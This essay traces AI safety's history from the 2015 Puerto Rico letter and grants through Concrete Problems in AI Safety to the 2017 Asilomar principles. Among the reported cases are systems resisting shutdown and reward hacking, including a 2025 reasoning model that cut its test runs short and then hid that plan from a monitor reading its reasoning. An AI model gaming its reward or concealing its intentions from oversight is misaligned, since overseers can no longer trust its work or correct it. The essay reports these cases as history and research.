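The second half of the paper applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Much of this comes from MIRI and Bostrom. One problem is how a system that rewrites itself could trust its successors, since Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving in the obvious way that an equally powerful system is reliable. Another is how to build a "corrigible" system, one that doesn't resist when people try to switch it off or change its goals. Russell and his co-authors discuss the intelligence explosion last and introduce it by quoting the AAAI panel's doubts. They don't mention extinction. The closest they come is quoting a question from Horvitz's Stanford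 study about whether superintelligences could one day threaten humanity.

They argue that long-term research is worthwhile as long as the chance of building such systems is more than negligible, just as people insure their homes against fire without expecting one. They warn against confident dismissal by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

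### Who signed, and what they agreed to

This wording attracted people who otherwise disagreed. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hawking signed the letter, and so did the sceptics Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, signed a month after publishing an essay called *AI Won't Exterminate Us—It Will Empower Us*, a title that nothing in the letter contradicts. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* welcomed the letter because the research priorities included autonomous weapons.

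A signature is therefore good evidence that a researcher thought it worthwhile to study how to make AI work as intended, but almost no evidence that the researcher was concerned about existential risk. Many readers nevertheless took it as a sign of that concern. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, an early report in the trade press, said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". As a result, a much stronger statement gained some of the authority of researchers who had signed only a mild one.

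People on LessWrong understood how delicate the situation was. In the comments on *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a post about the letter, one member asked whether they should sign in large numbers or avoid looking like a "giant LW puppy jumping up and down while barking loudly" just as serious people had started to pay attention. Another was impressed that Bengio had signed, since Bengio had responded to his question about the ethics of machine learning the year before by asking whether he was a reporter.

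The reported number of signatures depends on the date. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives over 70 on 11 January. A week later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 4,000. The familiar figure of 8,000 comes from later in 2015, and the Future of Life Institute reported over 8,600 for the whole year. By September 2026 the counter on the letter's page had reached 11,251. That page gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late.

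In July 2015 the institute helped Russell and others publish a second letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It had over 22,000 signatures by the end of the year, more than twice as many as the January letter, and made a far more specific demand. It isn't on the standard list of milestones, presumably because it was about a different danger.

### Musk's ten million dollars

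On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the institute for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This was a generous reading of the letter, which doesn't contain the word "safety". Musk had already been warning about AI for months, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers. He hardly needed persuading, but the conference gave him researchers to fund and made funding them respectable.

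The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* was skeptical, reporting that Musk had donated the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks".

The Future of Life Institute invited grant applications from 22 January, in much blunter terms than the letter had used. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) told applicants that creating superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last", a line from the article that Russell and Tegmark had written with Hawking. The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI went far beyond its current abilities. It also wanted projects too speculative or too long-term for the usual government funders.

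About 300 researchers and groups applied, asking for $105 million altogether. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, 13 of whom had been in San Juan. The annual report has the full list, and these nine grants show its range:

| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
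| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong | $121,642 |
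| Michael Webb, Stanford | The transition to an AI economy | $76,318 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI human values through concept learning | $20,000 |

The median grant was $125,000, and Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the money. Only two projects, which shared $350,000, had "superintelligence" in their titles, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes several other long-term projects on machines that modify themselves or forecasts of human-level AI. That page gives the total as $6.5 million, whereas the annual report gives $7.1 million and the grants listed there add up to about $6.7 million.

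Musk had capped his funding for this first round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise miss out. One reason was that Musk's money had to go out in equal parts over three years, so the institute could hardly spend it all if it funded any shorter projects. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the institute kept the other $4 million of his gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

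Open Philanthropy's account of the competition is unusually frank, considering that the institute's staff reviewed it before publication. Lempel had assessed the first round with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They thought the applicants were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led them to expect. The institute had advertised grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but it told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and ten of the 32 research projects received less than that. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the technique that was making people take AI seriously, was under-represented among the winners of the field's first open competition.

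### Soares's turning point

In July 2015 Soares, who had just become MIRI's director, published an essay called *An Astounding Year*. He had arrived in San Juan expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He called the conference the turning point and predicted that some people would one day see it as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

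Soares told readers that MIRI's summer fundraiser would open the next day, and his story suits that occasion well. Long-standing donors learn that their money helped bring about a "tipping point", and new ones learn that MIRI has ideas ready and lacks only people and funds. The story could still be true, but the fundraiser explains why he needed a turning point when a gradual change might have fitted the facts as well.

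Soares also wrote that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier. He puts MIRI's own research team at three, so the figure is plausible for technical work of the kind MIRI did, but it is probably too low if it includes everyone studying the dangers of superintelligence. Five people from Bostrom's institute alone are among the letter's prominent signatories, though not all of them worked on AI full-time.

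The "consensus" is harder to assess because the confidentiality rule covers the evidence. Soares describes agreement only that many challenges lay ahead, which Selman or Etzioni could have accepted as easily as Yudkowsky. Later in the essay he goes further and describes AI researchers as "pivoting toward investigating the alignment problem", but neither the letter nor the list of grants shows a change that large.

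Others were telling the same story within the year. The LessWrong post about the slides called the conference a "landmark", as did CSER (2017) and Belfield (2020). The Future of Life Institute credited the conference with helping to launch the process by which its cause "went mainstream" in 2015. It listed the first workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI among the results of its conference, letters and grants, and dated the workshop to the spring. But AAAI's conference took place in late January, three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference and days after the call for proposals. Workshops take months to organise, so preparations for this one must have begun before the Puerto Rico conference.

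### Dissent

The agreement in San Juan was among people who had accepted an invitation. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an audience in California that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng's comparison leaves open the possibility that the problem will one day be real, so his argument is about timing. Russell and his co-authors had partly answered it with their comparison to insurance, which is worth buying long before any fire. But Ng also implied that nobody can usefully plan for a settlement they can't yet picture, and the insurance comparison doesn't answer that point. Russell later gave a better reply, saying the right comparison was with a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. His comparison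 holds if AI researchers are trying to build human-level machines, and several people in San Juan had said openly that they were.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and Hawking for contributing to "feverish hand-wringing". The shortlist had also included campaigners for a ban on killer robots. Russell and his co-authors had evidently met similar accusations, because they end their paper by objecting to the label "anti-AI".

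AI safety still gained recognition in 2015. Ng and Atkinson were arguing with people they could have ignored a few years earlier, and a prize for the year's worst alarmists also recognized them, in a way. But the criticism shows that the subject became prominent before it became respectable.

### OpenAI as a sequel

Accounts of this period often turn next to OpenAI. On 11 December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced it as a non-profit laboratory to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. They became its co-chairs, and Sutskever became research director. Backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Musk and Sutskever had both attended the San Juan conference, and the founders spoke of benefiting humanity in much the same language as the open letter.

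The dates suggest a looser connection. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, by his own account to keep an eye on the technology. Altman isn't in the San Juan photograph. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. On 25 May he emailed Musk to suggest that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He doubted anyone could stop AI from being developed and thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

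The proposal came nearly five months after the conference, from a man who apparently hadn't attended, and his stated reason was Google's lead. The conference may have brought Musk and Sutskever together, and the letter may have made the project easier to explain to recruits, but there's no good evidence that the conference caused the project.

The email also complicates a later memory of San Juan by Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders. *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023) reports that Aguirre, speaking to Bloomberg Businessweek after the institute had called for a pause in AI development, remembered the mood as positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another", he said. He is right about the scale, but Google already owned DeepMind, Facebook had hired LeCun to run its laboratory, and Baidu had hired Ng. Kumar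 opened the institute's own press release of July 2015 with "rapid industry investment" in smarter AI. As Brustein points out, the 2015 documents do not mention the danger that self-interested companies might dominate the field, although the heads of several corporate laboratories had signed the letter.

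## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

In June 2016, half a year after OpenAI's launch, one of its researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three people from Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and one each from Stanford and Berkeley (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper described five ways a learning system can go wrong and suggested experiments on each. It gave researchers a place to start on making AI "robust and beneficial", which the open letter of 2015 had asked them to do without saying much about how to begin.

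The Puerto Rico conference played a small part in this. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition supported Paul Christiano, the author at Berkeley. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Karnofsky and MIRI's Jessica Taylor for discussions.

### Accidents instead of superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system does something harmful and unexpected instead. The definition covers both warehouse robots and superintelligence, but they did not want to dwell on superintelligence. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They cite critics on this point, including Ernest Davis, who wrote a hostile review of Bostrom's book. Near the end, they list the Future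 of Humanity Institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community".

In Google's blunter announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review reported the same day that Google was trying to find a middle way, while some AI experts thought talk of superintelligence was harming their field.

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, she recalled how often researchers had insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described problems worth solving whatever these researchers believed about the long term. Amodei and his colleagues expected their approach to be useful "across a broad variety of potential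 risks, both short- and long-term".

### One robot, five ways to fail

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and groups them by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are right but impractical to evaluate often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is fine, and the problem is how the robot learns or what it has learned from.

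Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. It will probably knock the vase over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains more breakable things than anyone can list. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore considers a general penalty on change. The simplest is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty compares the results of the robot's plan with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so that it counts only the changes the robot caused. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway across the room with a heavy box.

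Another option is to penalise influence, so that the robot doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. An existing measure called empowerment captures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its surroundings. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains that this measure is inadequate as it stands. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone.

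Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the job, as the vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research priorities did. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. A designer might notice that cleaner offices use more bleach and reward the robot for using it, but the robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives a real example, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

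"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten possible defences against reward hacking, none of them complete. Capping the reward discourages an agent from pursuing huge payoffs, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still collect the maximum by closing its eyes. Engineers could plant deliberate weaknesses as trip wires and stop the system if it exploits one, though a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, included in a list of engineering suggestions. The paper also mentions that a system whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

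Sometimes the designer can recognise a good result but can't check for it often enough. A user who spent hours inspecting the office could judge the robot's work well, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under a rug. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this problem scalable oversight and suggests semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but researchers judge it on all of them. The agent then has a reason to learn which of the easier signals predict the real reward, and hiding a mess only makes those signals less reliable.

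A learning system also has to try things out, and some things are dangerous to try. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common exploration methods ignore the danger because they choose some actions at random or assume that untried actions will turn out well. Engineers can write a rule for each known hazard, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but nobody could list every hazard for a system that runs a power grid. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests exploring in simulation first, or staying in situations the system can recover from.

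Distributional shift arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A robot that has learned its trade on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. In the paper's notation, the system trains on a distribution p₀ and then works on a different one, p*. Suppose that only the mix of inputs x has changed, while the relation between each input and its correct output y has stayed the same:

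p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)

Researchers can then correct for the change by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. If the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimates become useless. Researchers also cannot test the assumption, so the system may fail without warning. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for systems that can at least detect when they are performing badly.

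Most of the experiments that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes are small. To study side effects, researchers could have an agent push a block through a room of vases, arranged differently each time, and see whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to. To study oversight, they could train an agent on a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, and show it its reward in only a random 10 per cent of episodes. A doctoral student could run either experiment and publish the result without taking a position on superintelligence.

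### Polite and uninterested

David Krueger, who had given detailed feedback on the paper, started his doctorate around this time. In his memoir he describes 2016 as the era of the "respectful response". He credits the paper and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference with bringing the problem some legitimacy. Strangers at conferences mostly stopped mocking him. When he told them he was trying to prevent AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and wanted to change the subject. By his account, even Bengio, who had softened quickly, thought only that it was good for a few people to work on the danger while everyone else dealt with more pressing problems.

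Krueger remembers this as the first time he thought the field might be going mainstream, and he was disappointed. He says the same thing happened again later, so he is now wary of the feeling. That August, MIRI (2016) listed the paper among signs that alignment was "going (relatively) mainstream", in a post that also mentioned a September fundraiser.

Krueger is a campaigner looking back over a decade, with every reason to notice indifference, but his account matches what Conn reported that summer. Researchers had come to accept AI safety as a reasonable thing for a colleague to work on, but few seem to have concluded that they should worry about it themselves. If Krueger is right that this pattern repeated, AI safety's apparently steady rise to respectability was partly a series of apparent turning points that led to less than they promised.

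### MIRI's own version

MIRI had a similar idea a few weeks before the paper came out. In May it announced that half its team would spend at least a year on a research programme oriented towards machine learning (MIRI, 2016). The programme's agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), followed in July and surveyed eight research areas.

MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), compares these eight areas with the five concrete problems. All of the five except safe exploration have rough counterparts on MIRI's list. MIRI's examples are also domestic. In one, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to determine whether the cat counts as food. One line of research would have the robot notice its uncertainty and ask a person, while another would have it assume that anything doubtful isn't food.

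The other four areas on MIRI's list have no counterpart among the concrete problems. One, "averting instrumental incentives", is the problem of building systems that don't deceive their operators or compete for resources by default. This is close to the centre of Bostrom's argument, but Amodei and colleagues mention it only in passing.

The agenda is not on the standard list, probably in part because everyone who wrote it worked at MIRI, which many AI researchers had long ignored. MIRI also admitted that the agenda was less focused on present-day systems, so it offered less to students looking for a project. The Google-led paper, by contrast, became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it "the landmark paper" and bases its account of AI safety on the five problems.

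MIRI was changing its language too. According to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute renamed its older agenda from "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" to "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI said this was to distinguish it from the newer agenda, but the change also meant that neither title contained the word "superintelligence".

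### What the translation cost

Four years later, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Both were familiar with earlier agendas, since Critch had co-written MIRI's machine-learning agenda and Krueger had commented on the Google-led paper.

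Agendas written before 2016, or by people who cared less about pleasing machine-learning researchers, were no franker about existential risk, which suggests that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had not diluted the concern to please them. Critch and Krueger reviewed five agendas from 2014 to 2018, including two by MIRI, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. Even MIRI's 2014 agenda, which had "superintelligence" in its title, went no further than "catastrophic damage". Critch and Krueger also agreed with "Concrete Problems" about extreme scenarios, because they thought "AI safety" should cover problems of every size. They called the overlap between present and future problems "a feature, not a bug".

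A division of labour only works if somebody does the other half, though. In August 2016 MIRI wrote that without its own efforts the most long-term and poorly understood part of the problem would be almost entirely neglected, and it had just moved about half its research time to machine learning. As late as 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) complained that AI research lacked a systematic discussion of long-tail risks, including speculative long-term ones. (Both this complaint and the one from 2020 introduce papers that offer to fill the gap, so their authors had some reason to make it look wide.)

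Critch and Krueger warn that a method that works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. A student who uses a penalty to stop a simulated robot from breaking vases learns something useful, but doesn't learn whether the same penalty would restrain a system clever enough to look for ways around it.

On balance, leaving extinction out was a sensible way to get research done, and the paper kept more of Bostrom's argument than readers might expect from its tone. But the omission also let researchers work on AI safety without ever considering the danger that had motivated much of the field. Ngo later criticised this habit of conforming to machine learning. The paper's popularity is therefore weak evidence of how many of its readers took existential risk seriously.

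### The five problems and real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) raised a different objection. It came from the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI, and compared three of the five problems with real failures. The paper is older than its 2024 date, since *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists it among the papers of a 2020 workshop.

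For safe exploration, they chose two car crashes, reasoning that Uber and Tesla were both using public roads to gather data for their software. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. This resembles what safety researchers call absent supervision. But Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that they rarely did. The board attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, as researchers who study interruptible machines would want, but had come to rely on it too heavily to react.

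Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They use it to argue that whoever controls a system may knowingly accept harm to others. Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and published studies. A new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer after results from 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, too few to alter Watson's recommendations. The programme closed without winning doctors' confidence.

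Some of these cases fit badly. The Tesla belonged to a customer and wasn't trying out actions to see what would happen. A white truck against the sky looks more like distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe left out. The Netflix case falls outside the 2016 definition of an accident if the company foresaw the harm. But this partly supports their argument, because a definition based on the designer's intentions excludes harm that the designer is willing to tolerate.

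The crash investigations raise an objection that is harder to answer. Each case involved an obvious technical failure, yet the investigators still put much of the blame on how people and companies had used the available safety measures. Amodei and colleagues did say that no technical fix for side effects would replace thorough testing and careful design. They also praised research on fairness, privacy and abuse, but treated these as related topics, separate from accidents.

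Critch and Krueger, who started from the risk of human extinction, had a similar complaint. They noted that the 2016 paper did not directly address systems that serve several parties, and largely set aside deliberate misuse and the social conditions that make reckless deployment more likely. The two critiques appeared in the same year, one about present harms and the other about extinction, and in both, the objection was that the picture of a single designer and a single robot was too narrow. Dobbe (2025) returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

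### The five problems since 2016

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot example, including the wet mop, to explain what can go wrong. None of the five problems has a general solution, and researchers now often encounter them in language models.

Early work mostly took place in artificial worlds. Burden and colleagues describe two that followed AI Safety Gridworlds. In Safety Gym, an agent has to find its way past hazards, while SafeLife tests for side effects in a world based on Conway's Game of Life. Penalties on impact have reduced side effects in some of these tests. Separating good impact from bad is still difficult, because people want some tasks to change the world a great deal.

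Scalable oversight probably had the greatest practical influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested, among other approaches, training a model to predict rewards from a limited number of human judgements. Christiano, Amodei and others developed this into learning from human feedback, which companies later used to turn language models into chatbots. For tasks too difficult for people to judge, researchers have proposed breaking the work into parts that people can check, or having two models debate in front of a human judge. According to Burden and colleagues, the arguments that these methods would work on far more capable systems are stronger than the evidence from existing systems.

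Reward hacking, which the paper illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, has since appeared in AI laboratories' own training runs. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a reasoning model, rewarded for writing code that passed a set of tests, had learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run. A second model caught this by reading the first one's written reasoning, which often stated the plan. When the researchers penalised the model for such reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. Amodei and colleagues had warned of similar behaviour in 2016, when they wrote that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while continuing to misbehave.

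## The Asilomar principles, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second AI conference at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The participants agreed on 23 principles for the development of AI. Unlike the open letter of 2015, the principles mention existential risk by name.

### The conference

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and lists the participants. The institute's grant winners presented their work at a workshop from 3 to 5 January, and the main conference ran until the 8th. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors. The list has 156 names, about twice as many people as in the San Juan photograph, but omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk. Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng, who were not in the San Juan photograph, also spoke. So did Kate Crawford, who founded the AI Now Institute later that year with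 Meredith Whittaker, another participant.

The programme resembled the one in San Juan. Two of the five sessions covered human-level AI and superintelligence, and the other three covered economics, law and a review of progress since 2015. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, thought the mixture was deliberate. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he joked that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players and just happened to be in the area when Musk talked about superintelligence.

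One of the most popular talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoc who hid his study of the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". A conference is an effective way to end a taboo because researchers who have kept quiet for fear of their colleagues only need to see them applaud, whether or not they are convinced. The applause is therefore poor evidence of what the audience believed.

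### How the principles were chosen

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed the list into draft principles by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the draft significantly. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the participants on each version, and the final list included only principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

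At Alexander's table, a Harvard professor explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led everyone to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. But Alexander's girlfriend told him that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

The voting threshold probably shaped the list more than the arguments did. If everyone on Conn's list voted, 16 objections were enough to reject a principle, so a proposal that seriously divided the participants had little chance. The institute's account omits the versions that failed and doesn't give separate results for each principle.

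The institute then invited the public to sign. Its page *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) counts 5,720 signatories. An older breakdown on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about two thirds of the signatories at that point came from outside the field. The common claim that several thousand AI researchers signed could be true only if nearly all the later signatories were researchers.

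### What the principles say

Five principles cover research, thirteen cover ethics and values, and five cover "longer-term issues". The research group includes funding for work on beneficial uses of AI and better contact between researchers and policy-makers. The ethics group contains much that AI ethics campaigners were already asking for, such as privacy and explanations of automated decisions in court. It also includes the alignment of highly autonomous systems with human values. The longer-term group deals with the possibility that AI will far surpass people, and principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

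Signing the Asilomar principles meant more than signing the 2015 open letter, but a signer could still have reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with the principle on capability caution but was bothered by it. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

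Under principle 19, capability caution, nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagree about them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by pointing to cryptography, where researchers routinely plan for the worst case. It has aged better than the other principles, since anyone who assumed in 2017 that machines would never write working software or hold a long conversation was proved wrong within six years.

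Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. No such system existed in 2017. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to search for better algorithms. One of its discoveries cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is self-improvement in a limited sense, but it isn't rapid. The principle doesn't specify how fast the improvement must be before the measures apply, or what those measures are.

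Under principle 14, on shared benefit, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under two other principles, the wealth that AI creates should also be shared, and nobody should develop superintelligence for the good of a single state or organisation. Bengio linked this to safety because he thought people in a more equal society would be less likely to misuse AI. Principle 14 doesn't specify how much sharing is enough. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, took on investors in 2019 with a cap on their returns, and dropped the cap in 2025. At each step, its leaders could argue that the money would bring AI to more people.

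Race avoidance is principle 5: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Alexander explained that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. The principle doesn't rule out competition itself. The only arms race the list rules out is one in lethal autonomous weapons (principle 18).

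### The other Asilomar

Scientists already associated Asilomar with a 1975 meeting where biologists agreed to restrict their own research. The AAAI panel of 2009 had met there with that precedent in mind. Whatever the Future of Life Institute's reasons for choosing the site, people made the connection at once, and the first comment on Alexander's post began with the history of the 1975 meeting.

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the earlier meeting to an experiment planned in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that year that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene. He urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz gave it up.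 Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Biologists could now expect to do the same with many other genes, including dangerous ones.

In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species didn't already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how research could resume.

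The two conferences were about the same size, with around 140 people at the first. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* mentions lawyers, physicians and journalists alongside the scientists in 1975. The 2017 attendees came from a wider range of professions and included economists, philosophers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Both times, the organisers chose who came. The 1975 organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer of MIT, who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but left him out.

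The two meetings differed far more in what they produced. The biologists matched precautions to danger using four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* calls the most significant outcome of their meeting. They also ruled out some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Their recommendations became central to government guidelines, which scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health had to follow from 1976. The AI researchers of 2017 had no moratorium to lift and prohibited no experiments. No single funder could have enforced their principles, because some of the most advanced research took place inside rich companies.

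The agendas may explain part of the difference. David Baltimore, one of the organisers in 1975, opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses from discussion. Critics have attacked this ever since as a technocratic way of avoiding ethical questions, but the exclusions left the biologists with a problem narrow enough for specific rules. The organisers in 2017 allowed nearly every question about AI, from privacy to superintelligence, and needed 90 per cent of a very mixed group to agree on the answers.

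Even the 1975 rules had trouble with commercial competition. Stanford had applied for a patent on gene cloning three months before the meeting, and few attendees knew. According to Yi, Berg feared that publicity about the patent would disrupt the discussion of safety. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. The hazards the biologists had feared did not appear, and the authorities later relaxed the restrictions. The reader who brought up 1975 on Slate Star Codex thought the restrictions had only delayed research, and was glad that the AI conference had produced none.

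### California and the other lists

On 30 August 2018 the California legislature unanimously passed a resolution supporting the principles. The Future of Life Institute (2018) called this "legislation", but it was a concurrent resolution, which records the legislature's opinion and imposes no duties. The resolution is little known, but it still matters to the story of AI safety's respectability because legislators in the state where much of the AI industry is based endorsed a text on existential risk five years before governments signed one at Bletchley Park.

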